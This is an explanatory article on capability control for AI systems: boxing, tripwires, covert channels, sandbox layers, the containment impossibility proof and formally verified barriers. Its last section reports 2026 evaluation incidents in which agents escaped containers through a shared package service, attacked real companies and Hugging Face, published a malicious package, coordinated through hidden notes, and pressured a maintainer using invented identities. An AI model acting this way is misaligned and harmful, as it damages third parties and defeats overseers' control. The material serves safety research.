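# Capability control for AI systems: isolation, restricted channels and the conflict with machine learning

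## What is capability control, and what does it leave to alignment?

Capability control is the branch of AI safety that tries to prevent harm by limiting an AI system's capabilities or its opportunities to use them. For example, a program on a computer with no network connection cannot send email, whatever its goals. Alignment is the branch that tries to make a system's goals and dispositions match what its makers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that drew on over 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms".

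The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control from work on a system's goals, which he called "motivation selection", in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how people could keep control of a machine much more intelligent than themselves. He started from an old problem in economics. John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), illustrates it with a house-buyer who hires an agent to view houses. The buyer cannot check how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent, who will never live in the house, mainly wants the fee. In Bostrom's "control problem", engineers are in the buyer's place and an AI system is in the agent's. A cautious buyer might look for an agent who cares about the result, which corresponds to motivation selection. The buyer might also use the equivalent of capability control and keep hold of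 the chequebook, so that a careless or dishonest agent can do little damage.

### How developers make and use a learned system

Most current AI systems come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength. These strengths are the model's main parameters, and they determine its output for any input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

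A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns chemistry, law and cookery from the same text and does not store them separately, so a developer who wants it to lack some ability has no component to remove.

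Developers then refine the model with further training. They may show it sample answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. The score can come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

A model does very little on its own, so developers combine it with other software to make a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or a device. In a typical agent, the model still only produces text. The surrounding software recognises some of that text as a command, runs it, and puts the result into the model's next input.

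Training changes a model's parameters. In testing, developers usually hold the parameters fixed and score the outputs to find out what the model can do. In use, the parameters normally stay fixed too, but the outputs reach real people and equipment. The three phases overlap in practice, because developers train on feedback from users, and an agent may run code or search the web while it is still in training.

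### One chemistry model, treated in two ways

If a company's model answers chemistry questions for students and small laboratories, it will receive thousands of ordinary questions and a few about how to make something poisonous.

A developer who relies on alignment trains the model to decline those few requests. People rate its answers and score appropriate refusals highly, and reinforcement learning makes such refusals more common. The developer may add adversarial training, writing requests designed to draw out a harmful answer and training the model to handle them. The trained model still contains the relevant chemistry but tends not to reveal it. It might explain how to store a dangerous compound but decline to explain how to produce it. However, it must also decline harmful requests that nobody tried in training, and Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on such safeguards succeed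 less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. They also call people's approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour, because raters make mistakes and can reward answers that merely please them.

A developer who relies on capability control restricts what a model can do without changing its tendencies. For example, the developer removes papers on toxic agents from the training data, runs the model on a machine with no internet access, filters out hazardous instructions, and does not connect the model to chemical suppliers or laboratory robots. The model then cannot order reagents, however bad its tendencies are. These controls are blunt, so a filter that stops a poisoner may also stop a nurse who is treating a poisoning.

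These limits also don't govern how the model behaves within them, so capability control leaves that to alignment. The model can still tell a student that two cleaning products are safe to mix when they are not, and every barrier will let the answer through as ordinary chemistry. Tighter limits leave the model less room to act, but a service that answers questions has to leave it some.

Most developers would combine the two treatments. Bengio and colleagues use the term defence-in-depth for several independent safeguards, arranged so that others remain if one fails. The safeguards need to be independent because a model trained to refuse and a filter trained on the same examples may well miss the same request.

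### Bostrom's four methods

Bostrom divided capability control into boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, reproduce his summary of them.

Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the world only through a restricted channel that people have approved beforehand. An example is a computer in a locked room, with no network connection, that takes typed questions and prints answers. The extreme case is an oracle (a system that may only answer questions) that can answer only "yes" or "no".

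Incentive methods place the system in an environment where cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom's most developed example is a system whose only final goal is to collect secret number sequences, called tokens, which its operators hand over one at a time. In the figures IEET quotes, the first token gives the system 99% of all the value it could ever obtain, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating keeps that risk below 1%. Misbehaving therefore raises the risk by more than one percentage point, an expected loss of about 1% of everything the system could still gain. All the later tokens together are worth only another 1%, and a cooperative system will collect nearly all of that anyway, so the system would expect to lose more from a long-range scheme than it gained. Bostrom had doubts about the design,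 because a system that distrusted its operators, or feared that someone would replace them, might take dangerous precautions to secure its supply of tokens.

Stunting weakens the system itself, for instance by running it on slow hardware with little memory or by restricting the data it learns from. Bostrom argued that too much stunting leaves just another unintelligent program, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its limits.

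Tripwires are tests or detectors that trigger a shutdown. One might detect any attempt to use a radio, another a sudden jump in some skill, and a third changes in how the system represents its goals. Developers have to keep heeding the alarm, and Bostrom worried that they would lose patience with one that repeatedly halted their work. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) adds that people may not know what to look for, especially if the system is trying to avoid detection. It also proposes combining the two approaches by putting a deliberately weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) around a system whose main goal is to switch itself off. Any nearly dangerous ability would then let the system reach the switch and end the run.

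Bostrom regarded all four as temporary supplements to alignment. According to *Superintelligence 20*, notes from an online reading group on his book, he thought people would at some point want to select the motivations of their AI systems. A powerful machine in a sealed box is of little use, so its owners will want to open the box, and safety will then depend on the machine's motivations. Earlier notes from the group, *Superintelligence 13*, add that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer may meanwhile build one with no limits.

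According to the same notes, this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system might be nearly as useful as a free one, or useful enough to help its owners reach a safer position. The notes also include the view of Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, that Bostrom gave too little thought to cutting off the electricity, at the power station if necessary. There is also a practical argument for capability control. Kaindl and Ferdigg, who study how engineers specify what a system must do, judge that current methods could probably express Bostrom's four techniques as ordinary constraints, while goals that a system may revise for itself would need new theory.

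Bostrom's argument concerns machines far beyond human ability. It is weaker for a chemistry service today, where the people who build the barriers understand them better than the model does. How long that will remain true is an empirical question. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states explicitly that, for control to keep working, security, monitoring and enforcement have to scale with the capabilities of the systems they restrain.

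### The channels of an ordinary AI service

To limit a system, someone must first list its channels, meaning every path by which information or effects pass in or out. A commercial service has more channels than the textbook model, in which a sensor takes in information, a processor transforms it and an actuator acts on the world.

| Channel | What passes through it | A possible limit for the chemistry service |
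|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, sample answers and scores | Leave out papers on toxic agents |
| Prompts | Users' questions and files | Accept questions only from verified accounts |
| Tool results | Search results, documents, instrument readings | Connect one approved reference database |
| Text output | Answers that people read and may act on | Block hazardous instructions with a filter |
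| Tool calls | Commands to other software or to devices | Allow a calculator and no purchasing |
| Network | Traffic to and from other machines | Disconnect the machine altogether (an air gap) |
| Power | Electricity in; heat and a varying load out | Put the switch where only staff can reach it |
| Operators | Settings and repairs in; logs and impressions out | Require two people to approve any change |

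Some of these channels contain others. A web search is a tool call that travels over the network, so an air gap blocks it along with everything else that needs a connection, while a ban on the search tool blocks only that tool. Even text output, which looks like the mildest item in the table, can lead to physical actions and payments, because the reader can carry out whatever the answer recommends.

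Bostrom thought perfect isolation virtually impossible because somebody has to interact with the system, and people can be manipulated. He also pointed out that the currents inside a processor can produce radio waves, which are an unintended communication channel. Thorough physical isolation may therefore need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks these waves.

### Where a limit can sit

A limit can sit around the machine, on one of its channels, or in the model.

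Air gaps, sandboxes and locked rooms restrict an AI system from the outside. They work without interpreting its output, so a missing network cable blocks harmful and harmless messages alike. Bengio and colleagues rate sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, but note that it also prevents the agent from directly accomplishing some of the tasks people want from it.

A limit on a channel can be more selective, but then something has to decide what to let through. A content filter, for example, must judge whether a given answer is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues consider filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though filters use extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. A human reviewer can replace the filter, but people are slower and tend to trust a machine that is usually right.

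Developers can limit the model itself by filtering its training data or by "unlearning", which is further training that tries to suppress a particular ability. These limits are copied along with the model's parameters, whereas isolation and external filters apply only to the service that uses them. But limits within the model are hard to make precise. Data filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and current unlearning methods can be fragile or damage other abilities.

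Capability limits within the model are close to alignment, because refusal training also changes the parameters. The phrase "even if it tried", from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, helps to separate the two. A model that never learned how to make a compound, and cannot work it out, would fail even if it tried, whereas refusal training aims to keep a model from trying something it could do. Carlsmith draws the lines a little differently, treating a system's capabilities as internal and its options and incentives as external circumstances.

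### What the builder must know

Capability control does not require its builders to know what the system's goals are, or even whether "goal" is the right word for what training has produced. Withholding a connection to a chemical supplier guards against a malicious model, a confused one, and a well-meaning one that has misread an order. This is a considerable advantage because current methods for detecting deception in a model's internal computations are unreliable.

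Unlike the other methods in Bostrom's list, incentive methods belong partly to alignment because they depend on the system's motivations. The token scheme works only on a system that values tokens and weighs risks as its designers expect. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, notes that incentive arguments usually involve changing a system's environment, but that many also rely on hard-to-defend assumptions about its motivations.

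Capability control requires builders to know the routes to harm rather than the system's goals. They can block a route only if they have thought of it, or if they block so much that they close unknown routes too. Bostrom's chemistry example shows how they can miss one. Someone might give a system only facts about peptides, a class of small molecules, and assume that it will learn nothing else, but facts from one field often bear on others, and a sufficiently capable reasoner could infer a good deal from them. A list of known routes also goes out of date, because this year's model may be able to use a route that last year's could not. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and took part in cyberattacks.

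## How is an AI system isolated, and what can be proved about the isolation?

Computer scientists were trying to isolate untrusted software long before capable AI systems existed. The basic analysis comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, such as a firm that gives its accounts to a tax program. The program can harm the firm by doing the job badly or by passing the accounts to the program's owner. The firm may notice wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for bad work except certifying the program, but he thought engineers might be able to prevent leaks. He called preventing them the confinement problem.

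He sorted the ways information can leave a confined program into three groups. Legitimate channels carry output that the customer and the owner expect, such as the bill, in which a dishonest program could hide information. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read. Covert channels are paths that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. In an AI service, the answers on the screen are a legitimate channel, a shared disk is a storage channel, and the machine's varying use of electricity is a covert channel. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* explains that later researchers widened the term "covert channel" to include storage channels.

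Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This would be sufficient but is impractical, because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. A more workable rule lets the program call software that the customer trusts and confines any other software it calls. Lampson proposed "masking" for legitimate and covert channels, in which the customer decides in advance what an outsider will see. For example, the customer might fix the bill beforehand and have the operating system hold the program to a set pace. A less demanding option is to limit how much a covert channel can carry and accept a small leak.

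Whether a small leak matters depends on the secret. Millen recalls that US government guidance once treated 100 bits per second as a high rate. At that rate, copying out a model with one terabyte of parameters would take about 2,500 years. Copying out a 512-bit encryption key, Millen's example of a valuable secret, would take about five seconds, or less than nine minutes at one bit per second.

Covert channels are hard to remove because fixing bugs usually leaves them in place. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Steven Lipner re-examined Lampson's problem in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance by an unreasonable amount.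 Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### From the program to the room

Operators of AI systems use several layers of isolation, and each one depends on something that it cannot itself check.

The innermost layer surrounds a process, which is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory, and a sandboxing feature such as Linux's seccomp can block its access to system services it does not need. A process confined this way cannot read other processes' data or open a network connection. The protection depends on the kernel and on whoever wrote the list of permissions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, searched a public database of security flaws and found that people were still finding holes in such sandboxes.

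A software container is a group of processes with a private view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine. An agent can install software or delete files inside its container without affecting anything outside. But all the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can break the isolation of every container. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite Copy Fail, a flaw that could give a program greater privileges than its operator had allowed and went unnoticed in the Linux kernel for nearly ten years.

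A virtual machine has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among several virtual machines, so a fault in one machine's kernel should stay inside that machine. The hypervisor can also keep a virtual machine away from firmware, the software built into hardware devices. This isolation depends on the hypervisor and on the processor features that separate the virtual machines. Babcock and colleagues also found recent flaws in this layer and singled out graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for machine learning. In 2016 these chips had very complex firmware and shared memory with the host, but lacked the protections of ordinary processors.

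If an AI system has a physical computer, or host, to itself, no one else's program shares its processor and memory, which removes the leaks that need a shared chip. Cloud companies can get part of this benefit on a shared machine by dividing it up carefully. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that customers of Amazon's cloud service never share the small, fast memories closest to the processor cores. Even on a dedicated host, isolation depends on hardware that works as its maker describes, clean firmware and honest administrators.

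Network rules, such as those in a firewall, list the machines that the host may contact and block all others. The isolation holds only if the listed machines do not relay traffic further. Large models run on many computers at once, so a laboratory cannot forbid all connections. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expected developers to use a cluster in one data centre, with its machines connected to each other but not to the internet.

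An air gap removes the outside connection altogether, which eliminates the risk of a misconfigured firewall. It works only if people don't reconnect the system, and Babcock and colleagues warned that developers may create unintended connections while working around a technical problem. An air gap also does not block radio emissions, and in 2016 the main users of shielding against them were military.

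An isolated machine usually still needs new data, and a one-way link can supply it without giving the machine a way to reply. Operators who only want to get results out can reverse the link. But the sender on a one-way link never learns whether the data arrived. Millen describes a device from the US Naval Research Laboratory, the "data pump", that solves this by sending back acknowledgements. The acknowledgements create a covert channel, which the pump narrows by delaying them at random.

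Finally, a guarded room keeps unauthorised people away from the equipment, but the isolation still depends on trusting the people allowed inside. Few people need to deal directly with an experimental system, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Babcock and colleagues still saw a risk that an employee would deliberately release the system for ideological reasons, and they expected a working prototype to attract spies. The system might also persuade staff to help it, and that risk depends on how much its output channel lets it say to them.

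### What a test container has to do

Babcock and colleagues wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Like Bostrom, they regarded containment as temporary. They wanted it to let researchers test early versions, find faults and work on alignment. However, the tests needed to find out whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

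Their example is a system that learns to play a *Super Mario* game for the highest score. Human players have already found bugs in such games that let them skip levels or change the score directly. A learning system has no reason to treat those bugs differently from the intended rules. Without being hostile, it might also exploit a bug in the computer that runs the game, because doing so could raise its score.

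From this they drew up six requirements for an AGI container:

- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs, including information that persists from one test to the next.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that researchers see what the system actually computed.
- It supports tripwires that the system can neither remove nor study in detail.
- It makes tests reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same result.
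- It allows researchers to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- It keeps simultaneous tests from communicating with each other.

An air gap helps only to block unintended channels. A laboratory with no network connection still does not know whether its logs are accurate or whether the last test altered the firmware. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they thought developers could build a suitable container mostly from existing tools.

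They also classified containment by how much it burdens the people who use it. Light containment, such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, is about as much trouble as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work or the system. Examples include specialised hardware, and independent supervisors who watch the system in real time and take part in regular drills. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness. A laboratory might allow the system only a few yes-or-no answers, or put its data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

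The paper judged light measures sufficient for the AI research of 2016, but probably not for a system that could improve itself. It also says heavy measures would make any competitive developer fall behind. By its definitions, the containers and virtual machines in which companies now run agents are light containment.

The 2017 guidelines recommend combining different kinds of isolation mechanisms, because two tools of the same kind tend to have the same weaknesses. They distinguish physical isolation, restrictions built into a programming language, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulation, in which software imitates a processor one instruction at a time. They also call for detectors in the outer layers, so that staff can stop a system that has broken through the innermost layer before it gets further.

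Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) objected in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* that the mechanisms in this literature do not work together. They called this "stovepiping", a software engineering term for tools that run side by side without exchanging information. In their view, stovepiping concentrates risk and leaves gaps between the tools that nobody controls. For example, a sandbox might record a strange request without alerting the firewall's operators, who could have acted on it.

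Their argument is general and not supported by an experiment, and they partly overlook the detection system that Babcock and colleagues proposed. Integrating the layers, as they advise, also has a drawback, because two layers that rely on the same component can fail together. A laboratory can share alarms among its layers fairly safely, but sharing passwords, settings or a kernel makes the layers less independent.

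### How much three layers are worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent behind three layers, each of which fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail in the same run with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or once in a million runs.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three layers, such as a mistake in a settings file they all read. This is called a common-cause failure. Each layer fails in one run in 100, so the shared cause disables all three in one run in 1,000. The other failures remain independent and coincide in fewer than one run in a million, so they barely change the total.

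Over 100,000 runs, the laboratory should expect 0.1 joint failures if the layers are independent and about 100 if they share the cause. A fourth layer would reduce the chance of joint failure to one in 100 million per run if all four were independent, but the chance would stay at about one in 1,000 if the new layer read the same settings file. Giving each layer its own settings would help far more than adding another layer.

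Even the higher figure may be optimistic, because the calculation treats failures as chance events, and a capable agent that tries many approaches does not cause failures at random. If it finds a weakness in one run, other copies may find the same weakness in the next, so a low failure rate in the past would be a poor guide to the future.

### The proof that no general test for harm exists

If layers can fail, it would be useful to know beforehand whether a program is dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can determine this for every program. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will stop or run for ever.

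Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that used it to predict the second program's own behaviour and then did the opposite. The second program would run for ever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs for ever", so either prediction would be wrong.

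Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to a test for harm:

1. Suppose that a procedure *Harm(R, D)* exists. For any program *R* and input *D*, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Build a new program, *HaltHarm*, which runs *T* on *I* and afterwards runs a short routine that certainly harms people.
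3. *T* cannot hurt anyone, because it runs cut off from the outside world. So *HaltHarm* does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs for ever.
4. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm*. The answer reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be any program and any input, *Harm* would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist.

The proof extends from harm to containment by defining a control procedure that runs a program if it is harmless and blocks it otherwise. It also assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that the machine would take the state of the world as its input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Under these assumptions, no single procedure can contain the machine in every case.

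The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a much stronger claim than the theorem supports. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that the mathematics goes back to Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can determine any non-trivial property of what programs do. But programmers usually need to know only what a particular program will do, and they can often prove it. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

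A real computer also differs from Turing's mathematical machine in having a fixed amount of memory. A deterministic program that receives no further input must therefore either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Someone could in principle wait to see which happens, but the wait could be impractically long, since even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states. For any particular machine, then, the obstacle to finding out is size and complexity, which engineers can reduce by writing simpler programs.

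The theorem does not rule out a cautious checker. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control procedure that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe does not meet that standard, but it still blocks every harmful program. If it approved 700 of 1,000 harmless programs, the laboratory would lose the use of the other 300 but would run nothing dangerous. A checker that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods would leave a small but positive error rate, and a cautious designer can try to make every error a refusal of a harmless program.

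The third step of the proof also depends on isolation. *HaltHarm* behaves correctly only because *T* can hurt no one while it runs cut off from the world. The theorem rules out a perfect general test for deciding when to open an air gap. It does not show that isolation fails, because an air gap works without anyone predicting which traffic is harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as train-scheduling software. But they think a superintelligence restricted that tightly could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that these are particular problems too, and that engineers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs. It concedes, however, that the consequences of a complex program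 may be very hard to predict in practice. A neural network with billions of learned parameters is a good example, so CSER's reply is of little immediate help in proving what such a network will do. It is more useful for the barrier around the network, which can be a short program written to be verified.

### Proving the barrier instead

Engineers can already verify some barriers. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to a few essential functions. Its developers specified what each operation should do and proved, with software that checks every step, that the kernel's C code always follows the specification. For some processors, they extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. Further proofs cover confidentiality and show that one program cannot alter another's data without permission, a property called integrity. NICTA (2013), the Australian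 institute where the developers worked, described the confidentiality result as the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel, covering 8,830 lines of C.

Testing checks a kernel only in the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case in its model, including those nobody thought of. A proof is therefore especially valuable against a system that may find unusual cases.

Commercial cloud computing now uses the same approach. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced that Amazon Web Services had verified a small program that sits beneath its hypervisor and keeps customers' virtual machines apart. The models and proofs then ran to about 260,000 lines, and by 2026 Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000.

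The engineers proved that the program does what its specification requires, that it makes no memory errors, and that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged. For confidentiality, they proved that an observer would see the same thing whatever a customer's private data were, apart from information that the system is designed to release. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, though the proofs cover only the component that controls all access to customers' data, and within it only the operations for starting, running and closing a virtual machine. The proofs did not yet cover the management of some attached devices. The company plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

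For agents, Moon and Varshney put a verified layer higher up, in the framework, the software that turns the model's text into actions. They verified a small framework named PocketFlow without assuming anything about the model. Their proof replaces the model with an empty procedure that may return any action the framework recognises, in any order.

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework, a simple abstract one and a detailed one that follows the real program. Moon and Varshney first proved that the abstract version obeys the safety rules for any actions it receives. They then proved that both versions start in matching states, that every step of the detailed version has a matching step in the abstract one, and that whenever the abstract step is safe, the detailed one is too. The detailed version therefore obeys the rules at every step, for any sequence of actions. A chemistry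 service could use such a rule to ensure that no purchase order ever goes out. The guarantee would be the same for a weak model and a superintelligent one, because the proof does not depend on the model's abilities or goals.

Moon and Varshney show that the framework will refuse any forbidden request. They do not need to predict what the model will ask for, so the halting problem is not an obstacle.

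In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the method to most of the infrastructure that a dangerous AI system might use. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. An AI system could therefore write a program together with a proof that it meets a human specification, and a small, reliable checker could verify the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI system. Even a superintelligence cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. Special hardware would run only programs that came with a suitable proof. In their example of a terrorist who wants to make a virus, neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof of safety.

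Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such verification practical. Verifying seL4 took people an enormous effort, but language models were quickly getting better at proving theorems, and Moon and Varshney have since used such models to draft the specification and proofs for PocketFlow. Tegmark and Omohundro expected the verified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy. An AI system would find useful methods, which people or other programs would then rewrite as code.

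Developers can also settle for less than a full proof. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) proposes checking the software of AI sandboxes only for arithmetic faults, which are a common source of security holes. This takes far less work than verifying a whole kernel, but it gives no assurance about other kinds of fault.

### What a proof leaves out

Millen proved that an experimental secure kernel satisfied the standard mathematical model of secrecy. He then attended a meeting where the kernel's designer explained that a program with access to secrets could still signal to one without that access through their shared use of the disk. The proof was correct, but the model, which described who could read and write which data, did not represent this channel.

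seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs about the seL4 kernel hold. The hardware must work as the model describes, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) must be correct in the version for ARM chips, and so must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on closing these channels and on verifying a version for processors with several cores.

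The developers argue that a short list of specific assumptions is a strength, because a reviewer can examine it instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is a fair point, since it would be much harder to write down everything that an ordinary operating system depends on.

One assumption of the seL4 proofs is awkward for AI, however. Devices with direct access to memory must either be absent or behave correctly, and the original confidentiality proof required engineers to switch such access off. Graphics processors normally use direct memory access to move data quickly. Babcock and colleagues had already warned that the software controlling these chips is complicated and needs unusually high privileges. A laboratory that runs a large model on a verified kernel may therefore depend on a large piece of unverified software for most of the model's computation. The AWS proofs likewise assume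 that the hardware and the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, are correct.

Moon and Varshney's guarantee has a similar condition, which they call effect exclusivity. Every effect the agent has on the outside world must pass through the verified framework. The proof does not cover cases where the agent gets around the framework through a fault in the programming language, the operating system or the chip. They therefore recommend putting an ordinary sandbox underneath, though it is still unverified.

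A proof is also only as good as its specification, which people have to write or at least approve. Moon and Varshney took precautions against specifications that just restate what the code already does, since any program would pass such a test. Some requirements are easy to state exactly, such as "no data leaves this machine over the network" or Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They leave harder requirements, such as "don't drive humanity extinct", for later. Their DNA synthesiser would need a requirement of intermediate difficulty, a formal definition of which molecules are safe for people, and biology does not yet have one that covers every sequence.

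Most specifications that engineers can write exactly concern where information may go rather than what it means. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude properties such as truthfulness from their guarantee, so a verified barrier would still let through the chemistry service's wrong answer about mixing cleaning products.

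## How well has isolation held against capable agents?

A proof that a barrier is secure applies only to the barrier as its designers specified it. In 2026, the barriers around AI agents also depended on shared software services, contractors' settings, and how staff interpreted alarms. That summer, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents under test had attacked real systems or tried to deceive real people.

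All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent tries to break into a practice system so that testers can learn how much damage it could do. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from attempting this, because a filtered model would look weaker than it is. Safety therefore depended more heavily on containment than it does in ordinary use, where several safeguards operate together.

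### What the agents could reach

OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet. Each run had its own container, with separate controls on its network access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal service that held copies of packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this let agents install packages without contacting public sources directly.

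Many runs used this service with the same login, so an agent could leave a file there for another agent to read. This made the service a channel between runs as well as a possible way out. Babcock and colleagues had already required in 2016 that a container keep simultaneous tests from communicating.

Anthropic also meant its tests to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent must retrieve hidden information from another machine. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were connected to the internet.

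AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, including the freedom to download tools. Virtual machines protected AISI by separating the agents from its other systems, but the agents could still reach outsiders over the internet.

### What the agents did outside

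In OpenAI's July tests, agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their exercises, which it seemed likely to have. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of its live infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale.

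Anthropic's agents had no barrier to overcome, because the connection was already open. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, in three incidents, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
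- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

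In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, so the company widened it to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

AISI's agents used the access that AISI had given them. The institute ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases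 harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Anthropic's total works out to about one run in 23,500 (six of 141,006), and AISI's to about one in 12 (ten of 122). These rates are not comparable because every AISI run had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers all the runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained access.

### Who noticed

| Case | When the activity began | When the testers found it | What led them to it |
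|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July (the escape that led to Hugging Face) | 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual data leaving a test system |

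OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Its agents began leaving each other notes in the shared service in May, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

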